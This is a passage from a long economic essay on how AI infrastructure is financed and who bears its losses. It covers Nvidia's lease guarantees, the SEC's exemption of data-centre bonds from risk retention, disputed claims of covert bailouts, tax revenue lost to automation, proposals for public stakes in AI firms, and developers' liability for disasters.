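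All three guarantors could set terms before they signed, so their promises need not leave a project unchecked even if lenders look less closely.

### How Nvidia's guarantees concentrate losses

Nvidia took on a far larger commitment in August 2026, when it agreed to support the leases on an Ohio campus that SB Energy is building for OpenAI. Hudson Labs, a financial research firm, reports that these guarantees run for 20 years, are capped at $105 billion and shrink as the rent is paid. By 25 October, the cap on all of Nvidia's guarantees to its partners had reached $118 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Had Made No Guarantee Payments as of Oct. 25* (2026). Nvidia had paid nothing under them, and its obligations take effect gradually as builders finish each project. Colette Kress, the company's interim chief executive, said it would remain selective about future financing, according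 to International Business Times' *Nvidia's AI Financing Guarantees Hit $118 Billion* (2026).

The ceiling is about equal to the $115.8 billion of revenue that Nvidia reported for the three months to October. With sales that large, Nvidia could bear one tenant's failure. Several failures at once would be much harder to bear, because the slump that caused them would also cut Nvidia's sales.

An example shows why this matters to lenders. Ten AI companies each borrow 100 for a year. Each has a 10% chance of failing, in which case its lender recovers 50. The riskless interest rate is zero, and lenders charge just enough interest to break even on average. A chip maker may promise to repay any principal that lenders do not recover.

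| Situation | Each lender asks for | Chip maker's average cost | Chip maker's cost in a bad year |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No guarantee | 105.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Guarantee; failures are unrelated | 100.0 | 50 | 150 if three fail |
| Guarantee; all ten fail together | 100.0 | 50 | 500 |
| The same, but the chip maker has only 300 | 102.2 | 30 | 300 |

If the failures are unrelated, more than three companies will fail in the same year only about once in 80 years. If the companies all depend on the same demand and fail together, the average cost is still 50, but the chip maker pays nothing in nine years out of ten and 500 in the tenth. Lenders who know that the chip maker could pay only 300 charge more interest, though still less than they would without any guarantee. The guarantee therefore makes credit cheaper for all ten borrowers but concentrates most of their possible losses in the chip maker.

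Nvidia has other commitments that would hurt it in a slump. GfxSpeak's *Nvidia reports Q2’26–FY’27 earnings* lists $279 billion for supplies and manufacturing capacity and $29 billion in cloud agreements. It concludes that the strategy secures customers but makes Nvidia more dependent on their ability to pay.

Nvidia can gain from offering a guarantee on terms that would lose a bank money. If a guarantee costs 5 on average and wins an order with a profit of 30, Nvidia gains 25 even if it charges nothing for it. A bank has no chips to sell, so it would want to charge at least 5. Nvidia may therefore support weaker projects than an ordinary guarantor would. It still has a reason to turn down the worst ones, because its shareholders pay if a guaranteed project fails.

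### The $500 billion plan

On 10 August 2026 Nvidia (2026) announced a plan with Apollo, BlackRock, Blackstone, Brookfield, Goldman Sachs and KKR to raise more than $500 billion for AI infrastructure "over time", mostly from outside investors. The companies had signed memorandums of understanding, but the partnerships still depended on final agreements.

In Roytburg's account of how such a deal could work, an independent company borrows money to buy Nvidia's chips and the equipment around them. An AI firm leases the computing power, and its payments service the debt. Apollo, KKR and the others arrange that debt and sell it largely to insurers and retirement funds. Gillespie (2026) reports that the computing capacity itself will serve as collateral, which lenders can seize if the borrower does not pay.

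Nvidia's chief executive at the time, Jensen Huang, said that in some projects Nvidia might support up to 25% of the chips' residual value, meaning what they are worth when the financing ends. How much this protects lenders depends on what the percentage applies to. For example, chips that cost 100 might sell for only 10 at the end, when lenders had expected 40. Nvidia would pay 25 of the missing 30 if it covered losses up to a quarter of the original price, but only 7.5 if it covered a quarter of the shortfall.

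Analysts disagree about whether the plan makes the boom safer. Joseph Moore of Morgan Stanley thinks it eases worries about circular financing, in which a supplier funds its own customers, because outsiders would provide most of the capital. Vivek Arya of Bank of America argues that the chips make good collateral, since another operator can use them and Nvidia's software can extend their useful lives. Ben Thompson of the technology newsletter *Stratechery* calls the residual-value support "in a certain sense, a price cut". He worries more about where the money comes from, because insurers and pension funds are looking for safety.

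An insurer that buys the debt takes on a risk that Nvidia would otherwise bear, so the plan spreads losses more widely. But the insurer must still pay its annuities if the chips become obsolete. Its shareholders would lose first, and a large enough loss could threaten its policyholders. Arya's argument is also weakest in a general slump, when other operators would have spare chips too.

### The 5 per cent rule

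Before 2008 many American mortgage lenders sold their loans soon after making them, so they had little reason to care whether borrowers would repay. Congress responded in the Dodd–Frank Act by requiring those who package loans for sale to keep part of the credit risk. This requirement, called risk retention, is usually 5%, according to Latham & Watkins' *Latham Letter Delivers Regulatory Clarity for Data Center Securitizations*.

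A seller can meet the 5% retention requirement in different ways. On a $500 million deal, it might keep 5% of every class of bond, so a $20 million loss would cost it $1 million. Or it might keep $25 million of the most junior claims and bear the whole $20 million, which gives it a much stronger reason to check the loans against ordinary losses. Once losses pass $25 million, however, a seller that kept only junior claims has nothing more to lose, while one that kept 5% of every class would still share in them.

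On 23 July 2026 Latham & Watkins, a law firm that has worked on data-centre bonds since the first such deal in 2018, asked the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) whether certain deals fell outside the rule. SEC staff agreed six days later that they did. According to the law firm Dechert, a bond legally counts as asset-backed only if payments depend mainly on "self-liquidating" financial assets, which by their terms turn into cash within a limited time. A mortgage does this as the borrower repays it. In the deals Latham described, the company issuing the bonds owns the data centre, pays investors from the income left after running costs, and still has the building once the bonds are repaid.

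Such deals are exempt from risk-retention rules, and also from rules on conflicts of interest and requirements to report repurchase claims and outside checks of the assets. All these rules still apply to bonds backed by an ordinary mortgage on a data centre, and Almazora notes that these bonds form the larger market.

The letter states that it has no legal force, as Stan (2026) notes in *Data centre securitisation*. Akin Gump's *SEC Staff Guidance Clarifies the Exchange Act ABS Analysis* adds that the letter gives the view of staff, not a decision by the commissioners, and that different facts could lead to a different answer. Dechert considers the letter a restatement of a definition that lawyers had applied for years to rental homes and fibre-optic networks. It finds the speed of the reply more striking than the content, and thinks it suggests that SEC staff regard data-centre financing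 as a priority.

Dechert also expects the exemption to be less certain for deals in which nearly all the income comes from long leases that need little management. A data centre whose operator must keep finding customers is therefore more likely to be exempt than one with a strong tenant for 15 years, even though the latter is usually safer for lenders.

It is also unclear whether the reasoning fits Nvidia's plan. A lawyer quoted by Katten said that using a company's computing capacity in this way "sounds very similar to what Latham was describing". But Latham argued that data centres outlast the bonds and may rise in value. That is plausible for land, buildings and power connections, but much less so for chips, because newer models overtake them within a few years.

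### Whether keeping a share improves lending

Evidence from property loans suggests that retention makes lenders more careful. Craig Furfine studied American commercial mortgages around the end of 2016, when the retention rule began to apply to them. Loans in deals subject to the rule became safer than other loans. Their borrowers took out smaller loans relative to the value of their buildings and had more income to cover their payments, but they also paid higher interest.

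Adam Ashcraft, Kunal Gooriah and Amir Kermani studied deals made before the rule existed. Specialist investors examined the loans in those deals, then bought the claims that would lose money first. When these investors passed more of that risk on to others, the supposedly safer bonds in the same deal were more likely to default later. This suggests that it matters who still has money at stake after the resales, as well as who had it at the start.

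The evidence from home loans is more disputed. Benjamin Keys and colleagues found that risky mortgages to borrowers with credit scores just above 620, which lenders could sell more easily, defaulted 10–25% more often than those to borrowers just below it. They concluded that lenders had checked the easily sold loans less carefully. Ryan Bubb and Alex Kaufman replied that lenders used 620 as a threshold for their own checks whether or not they intended to sell the loans, so the pattern is weak evidence of how selling affects those checks.

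Data-centre deals differ from all of these because the company that issues the bonds usually owns the property. If a data centre is worth 100 and backs 70 of bonds, its owners already bear the first 30 of losses, so a 5% rule adds little. The rule matters more if the bonds reach 90 or 95. Stan reports that lawyers expect sponsors to hold less equity after the letter. Kevin Fingeret, a partner at Latham, said the rule had pushed sponsors into ownership structures that did not fit their aims. A fall in owners' stakes over the next few years would therefore be a better sign of danger than the exemption.

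### The dispute over covert support

Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer see the SEC letter as part of a wider effort to protect the AI industry from its losses. In that effort they include government contracts, a White House request on 12 November 2026 that agencies limit liability for cybersecurity incidents and, above all, the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which was before the House of Representatives when they wrote. They regard the bill as a covert bailout, even though no clause in it requires taxpayers to rescue anyone.

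The BAAJA permitting reform has since become law. The Senate passed it by 62 votes to 33 on 19 November, the House passed it by 249 to 176 on 1 December, and President Trump signed it on 3 December. According to Joule Post's *BAAJA Permitting Reform Becomes Law and Cuts NEPA Lawsuits to 150 Days* (2026), opponents of a project now have 150 days to challenge its environmental review, down from six years. Only people who commented during the public consultation can sue, and a court that finds a flaw can send the review back for correction but cannot cancel the approval. Federal agencies have until 1 June 2027 to rewrite their procedures.

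Supporters say the permitting law will reduce energy costs and red tape (Crosby and Sims, 2026, *Fossil fuels get guarantees. Renewables get promises*). Two Democrats and two Republicans wrote the Senate bill. It won support from major business groups, many unions, and the fossil fuel and renewable energy industries (Geman, 2026, *President Trump signs landmark infrastructure permitting bill*). The administration projects $1.5 trillion of investment (Inquisitr, 2026, *Trump permitting law cuts window to sue over energy projects*).

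Most of the opposition to the permitting reform bill had little to do with AI bailouts. CBS News' *House passes permitting reform bill that divided Democrats, sending it to Trump* (2026) quotes Democratic leaders who objected that the bill "guts" environmental review and weakens the rights of Native American tribes. Forty-six House Democrats voted for the bill and 165 voted against it.

Block defines a bailout as requiring a firm in distress and officials who intend to save it. The evidence that this law meets either condition is weak. Anthropic raised about $81 billion on the day the Senate passed the bill, so the strongest developers were very unlikely to be short of money. Geman describes the law as the result of years of lobbying that also covered factories and telecommunications. Some of its provisions are meant to make data centres pay for the grid upgrades they need, a cost that a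 law intended to rescue their owners would be unlikely to add. Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer can reply that AI shares were falling that month and that help attracts less attention when it arrives before a crisis. This might justify calling the law a precaution, but it does not show that legislators intended a rescue.

The law could also either reduce or increase losses. A failed project with secure permits and a power connection would be worth more to a buyer, so its lenders would recover more. But if permits are easier to get, developers will build more data centres, and existing ones will earn less rent. The law may then lower the value of a site that an investor bought because permits were scarce.

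Campaigners have a stronger case that several policies together encourage the industry to expect help. AI Now Institute's *Reject the Bailout for AI Firms* points to federal adoption of AI, export promotion and a $1 billion loan to restart a nuclear plant that will supply Microsoft's data centres. The government has also taken shares in some technology companies. Climate and Community Institute's *AI First* (2026) argues that such measures create a sense that AI is "too strategic to fail", but a list of policies cannot establish that investors believe this.

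The exemption in the SEC letter, by contrast, commits no public money. It moves risk from those who arrange bonds to those who buy them. Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer worry mainly that it will let risky AI debt spread more easily through the financial system. If that happened, a crash would hurt more insurers and pension funds, and officials would find it harder to refuse a rescue.

### Looking for a belief in rescue

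If lenders expect the state to protect them, AI debt should carry lower interest rates than its risks justify, but it is difficult to know what rates the risks justify. Almazora quotes an August 2026 note in which Morgan Stanley found that spreads on the bonds of large technology and data-centre companies had widened meaningfully, while spreads on asset-backed data-centre bonds remained close to their lowest of the year. Morgan Stanley attributed the widening mainly to the quantity of new debt. The low spreads on the asset-backed bonds could reflect hopes of a state rescue, but they could also reflect good tenants or the small number of bonds for sale.

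The effect of a possible rescue on interest rates is probably too small to detect easily. If a borrower has a 3% chance of default each year and lenders would lose 40% of their money, the lenders need about 1.2 percentage points of extra interest. A 10% chance of rescue would reduce that by only 0.12 points. Ordinary market movements are much larger. The yearly cost of insuring the debt of Oracle, which was borrowing heavily to build data centres for OpenAI, more than doubled between September and early December 2025, to over 1.2% of the sum insured. Lenders had clearly become more worried, but the price alone cannot show whether they would have worried even more without hope of a rescue.

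The statements of 5–7 November 2025 resemble a natural experiment. OpenAI's finance chief raised the idea of a federal backstop on 5 November, and the White House's AI adviser ruled out a bailout on 6 November. If investors had been counting on help, share prices should have risen and then fallen. The Nasdaq, a share index dominated by technology companies, did rise by about 0.6% on 5 November and fall by about 1.9% on 6 November.

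But it had also fallen by about 2% on 4 November, before anyone mentioned a backstop. On 6 November investors learned that American employers had announced far more job cuts in October than a year earlier. OpenAI had no publicly traded shares or bonds whose prices could have reacted, and share prices are a poor measure of a promise that would mainly have protected lenders.

Investors' own statements give no sign of such a belief. In Nvidia's August announcement, senior executives of the six financial firms cited scarce computing power, strong demand and attractive long-term investment opportunities, and none mentioned public support. This is weak evidence, though, because executives promoting a new investment are unlikely to say that taxpayers might have to rescue it.

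The private guarantees are more informative. Lenders who were sure that the state would repay OpenAI's debts would have had little use for up to $105 billion of support from Nvidia. Their reliance on it suggests that they took the possibility of a loss seriously. They might, however, think that the government would let OpenAI fail but would have to save Nvidia. In that case, the expected rescue of Nvidia would make its guarantee worth more, and lenders to OpenAI's landlord would benefit without expecting a rescue of OpenAI.

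Other motives are easier to document. Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the quarter to October 2026 was $107.6 billion, up 110% in a year. A company that sees its rivals buying chips on this scale has a strong reason to keep up. The sales show how much Nvidia's customers were willing to spend, but not whether AI users will eventually pay enough to cover the cost, and Nvidia helped some of those customers fund their purchases. Buyers may also be too optimistic, as telecoms investors were in the 1990s without any general promise of rescue.

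To separate the effect of these motives from that of an expected rescue, a researcher would need to compare pairs of AI borrowers with similar tenants, debts and prospects, where lenders expected the state to rescue only one of each pair. Researchers studying banks had thousands of them to compare, but there are few leading AI developers, and most have no traded bonds. The available data cannot show whether an expected rescue has led anyone to lend to an AI company at a lower rate or to build more.

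## When the public budget bears the cost

AI could cost taxpayers a great deal even if no government rescues an AI company. The state would lose tax revenue from displaced workers and pay them benefits, and it would collect less tax on investors' gains if AI shares crashed. Some American politicians want the public to own part of the AI companies so that it shares in their success, but ownership would also give the government a reason to protect those companies.

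### Lost taxes on wages

Most rich countries tax wages more heavily than profits, so a shift of income from workers to owners reduces revenue even if the economy does not shrink. The OBR (2026), Britain's official budget forecaster, considers a scenario in which wages and salaries fall from 40% of GDP to 20% by 2075–76. It puts the average tax rate at 46% on wages and 27% on profits. Shifting 20% of GDP from wages to profits would therefore reduce tax revenue by 20 × (0.46 − 0.27) = 3.8% of GDP. The OBR took this fall in the wage share from the upper end of published scenarios, and its main forecast assumes no fall.

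Economic growth might make up for the loss, but that depends on public spending. Bastani, Graetz and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure*, model the European Union with tax rates unchanged. In their main scenario, machines take over another 5% of tasks in private firms and 2.5% in public services, and output grows by 12%. If health care and education expand with demand, the budget deficit rises by nearly 1% of output. If governments hold those services at today's level, the deficit falls by 1.5%. The model leaves out any rise in unemployment.

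American forecasts look better, for a similar reason. In *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026) estimate that if productivity grew half a percentage point faster each year, federal debt after 30 years would be lower than currently forecast by 39% of GDP. But 30 of those 39 points come from assuming that public spending grows more slowly than the economy, which Congress has seldom allowed for long. In their most disruptive scenario, productivity growth rises by a full percentage point and all the extra income goes to wealthy owners of capital, who pay about 15% tax on it. Debt is then lower by 49% of GDP. If high-paid workers shared the gains, the average tax rate would be about 26% and debt would be lower by 94% of GDP.

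*Public Finance in the Age of AI* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026) considers a more extreme future in which machines can do almost all paid work. Taxes on wages would then raise almost nothing, just as more people need help, and governments would have to rely on taxing consumption. (Korinek has an unpaid seat on an advisory council at Anthropic, which had no input into the paper.) *Bad Taxes Would Slow AI Innovation* (2026), from the technology think tank ITIF, warns against assuming that AI will quickly destroy the tax base. *Artificial Intelligence and Its Potential Effects on the Economy*, from the US Congressional Budget Office, treats even the direction of AI's effect on the federal budget as uncertain.

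### Lost taxes on share gains

A fall in share prices could reduce tax revenue within a year. Capital gains tax applies to the difference between a share's purchase price and its selling price, so taxable gains fall by a larger percentage than share prices. If an investor paid 60 for a share that now trades at 100, a 20% fall in its price halves the taxable gain from 40 to 20. Investors may also put off selling, which delays the tax on any remaining gain.

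California's budget is unusually exposed to an AI downturn. In May 2026 the Legislative Analyst's Office, which advises the state legislature, forecast that the three largest state taxes would bring in $25 billion more over three budget years than the governor's budget had assumed. CalTax (2026) quotes the office as saying that almost all of this comes from enthusiasm about AI and the related stock market boom, and that it doubts this will last. Tax on employees' stock options at some of the largest technology companies made up about 10% of the income tax that the state's employers withheld in 2025, according to Piedmont Exedra's *California tax revenue getting a boost from AI boom*. The office thinks the market looks like a speculative bubble.

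Californian officials have allowed for some of this risk. The Legislative Analyst's Office (2025) had already declined to assume that recent gains would continue. The governor's revised budget of May 2026 assumes that taxable capital gains will fall by about 13% in 2026 (Sisney, *"Upside" and "downside" for May Revision estimates*) and leaves out possible revenue from share sales by AI companies. Britain has a smaller version of the problem. In March 2026, the OBR raised its forecast for capital gains tax largely because share prices had risen (Resolution Foundation, *Understatement of the year*, 2026).

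### How public support could speed up automation

Governments would also have to spend more on displaced workers. American unemployment insurance usually pays about half of a worker's former wage, up to a cap, for 26 weeks. Covering a million people who had each earned $50,000 would cost at most $12.5 billion. Dynan and colleagues also discuss wage insurance, which tops up the pay of people who have to take lower-paid jobs, and a universal basic income. Paying everyone $15,000 a year would cost more than $5 trillion, nearly as much as the federal government now spends on everything except defence and interest.

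Expecting this support could lead firms to automate jobs even when doing so leaves the country worse off. Suppose a firm can save 10 by replacing a worker with software, and the worker would lose 15 while looking for another job. Workers who foresee this risk will ask for severance pay or higher wages to cover it. The firm would then have to pay 15 to save 10, so it keeps the worker. But if the state will pay the displaced worker 8, the worker needs only 7 from the firm, which now gains 3 by automating the job. Taxpayers lose 8, so the country as a whole loses 5.

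If the firm had to repay a share *e* of the benefit through its taxes, it would gain 3 − 8*e* from replacing the worker, so it would keep the worker once *e* passed 37.5%.

This argument depends on workers being able to make their employer pay for the risk. Someone who took a job before anyone expected AI to threaten it probably has no agreement requiring this. Without one, the firm will ignore the worker's loss of 15 whether or not the state helps, and cutting benefits would hurt the worker without saving the job.

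Taxes may encourage automation even if displaced workers get no support. Bastani and colleagues cite research by Daron Acemoglu and others, who argue that the American tax system favours machines over workers and has caused too much automation. According to Dynan and colleagues, abolishing payroll taxes would cut the cost of employing people by roughly 15%. A firm that automates to avoid those taxes is responding to a cost that the state imposes, not counting on public help.

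### Evidence from unemployment insurance

American unemployment insurance is the closest real case, because employers pay only part of the cost of their layoffs. States raise a firm's tax rate after it lays people off, a practice called experience rating. But the rate has a ceiling, so a firm that already pays the maximum can lay off more workers without paying more tax. If a worker draws $5,000 in benefits and the firm's later taxes rise by $3,000, other employers cover the remaining $2,000, which in effect subsidizes the layoff.

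Martin Feldstein argued in *Temporary Layoffs in the Theory of Unemployment* (1976) that this subsidy encourages firms to send workers home when business is slow and recall them later. He went on to estimate that unemployment benefits accounted for about half of unemployment due to temporary layoffs. In *On Layoffs and Unemployment Insurance* (1983), Topel attributed about 30% of such unemployment to just the benefit costs that firms do not repay.

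Later research supports the basic finding. *The Effects of Unemployment Insurance Taxes and Benefits on Layoffs*, which uses records of individual firms and workers, attributes over 20% of temporary layoffs to incomplete experience rating. Card and Levine (1994), in *Unemployment Insurance Taxes and the Cyclical and Seasonal Properties of Unemployment*, found fewer temporary layoffs where firms bore more of the cost, and the difference was largest in recessions. Komatsu (2024), in *Temporary Layoffs and Unemployment Insurance*, found that unemployment insurance still leads firms to lay off workers they would otherwise have kept.

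These studies show that employers respond when someone else pays for their layoffs, but most of the layoffs studied were temporary. A worker who earned $50,000 might receive $12,500 in benefits. If the firm repays 60% of that, the subsidy is $5,000, or a tenth of a year's pay. That could easily decide whether a factory closes for a month. A firm that wants to replace a worker permanently compares the cost of software with many years of wages, so the same subsidy probably matters much less.

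The effect on layoffs also depends on the form of support. Wage insurance pays out only after someone loses a job, so it could subsidise layoffs as unemployment insurance does. People receive a basic income whether or not they have a job, so a layoff would not increase it.

Making firms pay the full cost is not an obvious solution either. Darling (2024), in *Creating a More Dynamic Unemployment Insurance System*, argues for abolishing experience rating because it also discourages hiring, especially of young people, whom employers consider risky. A firm that faces a large bill for any future layoff might buy software from the start instead of hiring someone. The evidence also concerns employers that would use AI, whereas the companies that develop it would benefit only indirectly, through higher sales.

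### When the guarantor runs short of money

A government that has lost revenue and is paying more in benefits may be less able to honour a guarantee. On 30 September 2008 the Irish government guaranteed the deposits and most of the debts of six banks, about €440 billion in all, more than twice the country's annual output. According to *A Pyrrhic Victory?* (2014), by Viral Acharya, Itamar Drechsler and Philipp Schnabl, the yearly cost of insuring the banks' debt against default fell overnight from about 4% of the sum insured to 1.5%. But the cost of insuring the government's own debt more than quadrupled within a month, to over 1%, and reached 4% within six months.

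Ireland eventually put about €64 billion into its banks, and in November 2010 it had to ask the European Union and the International Monetary Fund for emergency loans. Acharya, Drechsler and Schnabl found that bank rescues in other countries also shifted risk from banks to governments. After the rescues, the credit risk of banks and their governments rose and fell together. Banks owned government bonds, which lost value as the state's finances weakened, and the state's promise to support the banks was also worth less.

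Lenders to an AI company would have to allow for the same weakness. In the earlier data-centre example, they asked for 80 when they were certain of a full rescue and 92.5 when they thought the chance was 50%. They would also ask for 92.5 if they were certain of a rescue but expected the state to cover only half their shortfall.

The United States is in a much stronger position than Ireland was. Hepp's upper estimate of lasting losses on AI loans and bonds, $140 billion, is less than half a per cent of American GDP, whereas Ireland's rescue cost over a third of its annual output. The American government also borrows in its own currency. Lenders to AI companies therefore have more reason to doubt its willingness to cover their losses than its ability to do so. That could change if it also tried to protect shareholders, whose possible losses run to trillions of dollars, or if its debt rises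 from 101% of GDP to 175% over the next 30 years, as the Congressional Budget Office projects. Heavier debt might also make it more believable that the government would refuse to rescue anyone, which would reduce moral hazard.

### Proposals for public ownership

On 5 June 2026 President Trump told reporters that the public could have "a partnership in this revolution" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*). He said the government might take stakes in leading AI companies and named OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (Tech Times, 2026, *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI*). Under a separate proposal, OpenAI would donate shares to a "Public Wealth Fund". Tech Times described Anthropic as "sitting it out". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued that billionaires should support well-designed progressive taxes before voters impose worse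 ones. On 22 June, Hale (2026, *'It would make 'em rich'*) reported that Trump was still exploring public stakes.

Senator Bernie Sanders went much further with his bill of 18 June, which would impose a one-time 50% tax, payable in shares, on the largest AI companies. The tax would apply to companies with annual sales above $200 million, according to Fortune, and firms that also had other businesses would have to split off their AI operations. Sanders' office values the fund at $7 trillion in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. A 5% dividend would bring in $350 billion a year, or a little over $1,000 for each American, but a company that needs its cash for chips and data centres might not pay one. About seven in ten Americans surveyed in June supported transferring half of AI companies' shares to a public fund, according to Fortune.

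Sanders argues in *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies* that the wealth from AI should benefit everyone because AI draws on humanity's collective knowledge. Korinek and Lockwood instead see public shares as insurance for the budget, since profits from AI are likely to rise if AI reduces tax revenue from wages.

But that insurance would fail in a crash, because the state's shares would lose value at the same time as its tax revenue fell. Suppose the state would lose 40 in wage taxes if AI succeeded and 30 in capital gains taxes if AI shares crashed. If the state's shares gained 50 in the first case and lost 50 in the second, it would gain 10 overall if AI succeeded and lose 80 in a crash. Cameron (2026) argues in *Silicon Valley Socialism* that AI companies are very different from the industries that usually finance such funds. Norway, for example, invests its oil money in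 thousands of foreign companies, so its fund does not depend on the price of oil the way Sanders's fund would depend on AI.

The fund would hold half the shares in AI companies, so it would bear half the loss if they fell in value. Sanders's office says the companies would bear the losses and the federal government would not. The public would have paid nothing for the shares, but a government that had started sending everyone $1,000 a year would have to stop the payments or find the money elsewhere.

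### How ownership changes the state's choices

Splitting gains and losses equally does not by itself encourage anyone to gamble. In the earlier two-step game, the cautious plan earned the firms 10, and the risky one earned 8 on average if nobody expected a rescue. If the state owned half of each firm, private owners would expect 5 from the cautious plan and 4 from the risky one, so they would still choose the cautious one.

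The difference comes in a crisis. In that game, the firms lost 40, which a rescue would shift to taxpayers. Suppose their bankruptcies would cost everyone else 30 instead of 60. A state with no shares would then refuse a rescue, but a state with shares would also bear part of the firms' own loss if it refused.

| State's stake | Public cost of refusing | Public cost of a rescue |
|---:|---:|---:|
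| 0% | 30 | 40 |
| 25% | 40 | 40 |
| 50% | 50 | 40 |

With a stake above 25%, the state prefers to rescue the firms, even though this also spares the private owners their losses. If those owners can predict this, they expect their half to earn 8 under the risky plan and 5 under the cautious one, so they choose the risky plan. The public then earns nothing on average, because its gains as an owner only cover the cost of rescues. It would have earned 5 under the cautious plan.

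Kimball (2026), in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies*, warns that ownership would give the government an incentive to make sure the companies never failed. But Sanders also wants a seven-member commission to vote the public's shares and block harmful decisions. With enough votes, the commission could stop the private owners from pursuing a risky plan. A fund that never voted would give the government the same reason to rescue the companies but no say over the risks they took.

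Ownership could also make officials slower to regulate. Suppose a safety rule would cut a company's profits by 40 and prevent an average of 60 in harm. Officials who counted all the costs and benefits would adopt it whether or not the state owned shares. But if much of the harm would fall on other countries, or come after they had left office, they might count only 15 of it. With the corporate tax rate at 21%, the rule would cost the government 8.4 in tax revenue, so they would still adopt it. If the government also owned half the shares, the rule would cost it about 24, and they would reject it.

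*How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy* (Wilkins and Tucker, 2026) argues that critics of public stakes overlook their civic benefits. Dynan and colleagues suggest that ownership would be harder to reverse than a tax, which a narrow majority in Congress can cut. They also ask whether political pressure would gradually turn a passive fund into an active one.

### Donated, bought or taken in return for aid

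How the state gets its shares affects what companies and investors expect. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that AI companies may want public shareholders as insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and weak profits. Suppose a company worth $800 billion donates 2% of its shares, or $16 billion. Cheaper borrowing would hardly justify the gift. With the 3% yearly chance of default and 40% loss used earlier, a 10-percentage-point rise in the chance of a rescue would save $120 million a year on $100 billion of debt. But the donation would pay for itself if it made a 50% tax like Sanders's four percentage points less likely.

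If the state takes shares through a tax, the company has less reason to expect goodwill, but investors may fear that the state will do it again. Suppose a project costs 100 and returns 120 on average. Investors would expect to lose money if they thought the chance of another 50% levy was more than one in three. Korinek and Lockwood consider one-time taxes on existing capital impractical partly because of this fear of expropriation. Other scholars still favour collecting such taxes in shares. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites a proposal by Jeremy Bearer-Friend and Sarah Polcz to tax generative AI companies this way.

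If the state buys shares at the market price, it takes nothing from existing owners but puts public money at risk. Dynan and colleagues point out that buying shares with borrowed money is a leveraged bet, and that a budget will look healthier than it is if it includes the expected returns without adjusting for risk. Paying too much for new shares in a struggling company would be a covert rescue.

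Taking shares in return for aid can weaken owners' incentive to gamble, as long as they know the terms in advance. In the original game, a free rescue made the risky plan worth 16 to the firms' owners, against 10 for the cautious one. If the state instead took 80% of the rescued firms' shares, the old owners would keep only 8 of the 40 that the rescue saved. The risky plan would then be worth 0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 32 = 9.6, so the owners would choose the cautious one. But the state would become the main owner, which would give it more reason to rescue the same firms again. It would have to sell most of its shares before the next crisis for anyone to believe it might refuse.

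## Who pays when an AI system causes a disaster

If an AI system helped someone shut down a power grid or spread a disease, the developer might pay for only part of the harm, either because it lacked the money or because the government covered some of the losses. A developer that expects this has less reason to prevent such a disaster.

### Harm larger than the company

A company is judgment-proof when it has too few assets to pay for the harm it could cause. The economist Steven Shavell worked out the consequences in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). Suppose an AI developer is worth $10 billion, and each year there is a 1% chance that its system will cause $100 billion of harm. Its owners can lose at most $10 billion, so they count only a tenth of the harm when they decide how much to spend on safety.

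| Precaution | Yearly benefit to everyone | Yearly benefit to the owners |
|---|---:|---:|
| Halves the chance of disaster | $500 million | $50 million |
| Halves the harm, to $50 billion | $500 million | 0 |
| Reduces the harm to $4 billion | $960 million | $60 million |

The owners would pay nothing for a safeguard that only halved the harm, because a $50 billion disaster would ruin them just as a $100 billion one would. Some AI safeguards, such as a quick way to shut down a system, only limit the damage after something has gone wrong.

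Shavell also showed that a judgment-proof company has little reason to buy liability insurance. Full cover would cost this developer at least $1 billion a year but save its owners an average of only $100 million. A law requiring the developer to buy full cover would give its owners the full incentive to be careful if the insurer cut the premium by $500 million when the developer halved the chance of disaster. But the insurer would have to be able to pay $100 billion and to see which precautions the developer took.

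The economist Randolph Beard pointed out an opposite effect. Victims cannot collect money that a company has already spent on safety, so precautions cost the owners less than they seem to. If the chance of disaster is 50%, $100 million of precautions costs them $50 million on average. If the chance is 1%, it costs them $99 million, so the effect hardly matters for rare disasters.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* finds strong evidence of the judgment-proof problem in polluting industries. Al Ringleb and Steven Wiggins estimated that attempts to escape liability increased the number of small American corporations by roughly a fifth between 1967 and 1980. Judson Boomhower studied a Texas rule that required oil and gas producers to arrange financial cover in advance, which made it harder for them to avoid clean-up costs through bankruptcy. Small producers then did less environmental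 damage and also produced less.

### How much an AI developer could pay

Cristian Trout, who wrote *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* in December 2025, works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a startup that insures AI products. Other organisations funded the research, but his employer could gain from greater demand for AI insurance.

Trout asked which developers could survive a sudden liability of $20 billion, which he considered the most that private insurers could cover for one company. He thought Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could pay easily, but that most AI startups would probably go bankrupt. Anthropic, which he valued at about $60 billion, might be able to raise more money, and he was unsure about OpenAI.

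Some of these figures are now far out of date. At its offer price in November 2026, Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion, so $20 billion would be little more than 1% of its value. But most of that value comes from investors' hopes of future profits, which a disaster could destroy long before a court awarded damages. If the shares lost 90% of their value, the company would be worth $150 billion, enough to cover claims of $20 billion but not $200 billion.

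Trout concludes that judgment-proofness is not the main reason large developers might take too little care. He doubts that the heads of OpenAI and xAI would act very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash to cover accidents. This is only an intuition, but he supports it with a model by Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric, in which a company's care depends on which kind of failure it fears most.

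Suppose a startup has a 20% chance of failing this year for lack of customers and a 0.1% chance of causing a ruinous accident. If releasing a model early cuts the risk of running out of customers to 15% but doubles the risk of an accident to 0.2%, the startup's chance of survival rises by about 4.9 percentage points. It would have good reason to release early even if it expected no help from the state and would lose everything in an accident.

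### When someone else is expected to help

In 1975 the economist James Buchanan described the Samaritan's dilemma. A charitable person would like others to look after themselves but would rather help them than see them suffer. People who expect this help make less effort to look after themselves. This is a form of time inconsistency in which the reason for breaking a promise not to help is compassion rather than economic damage.

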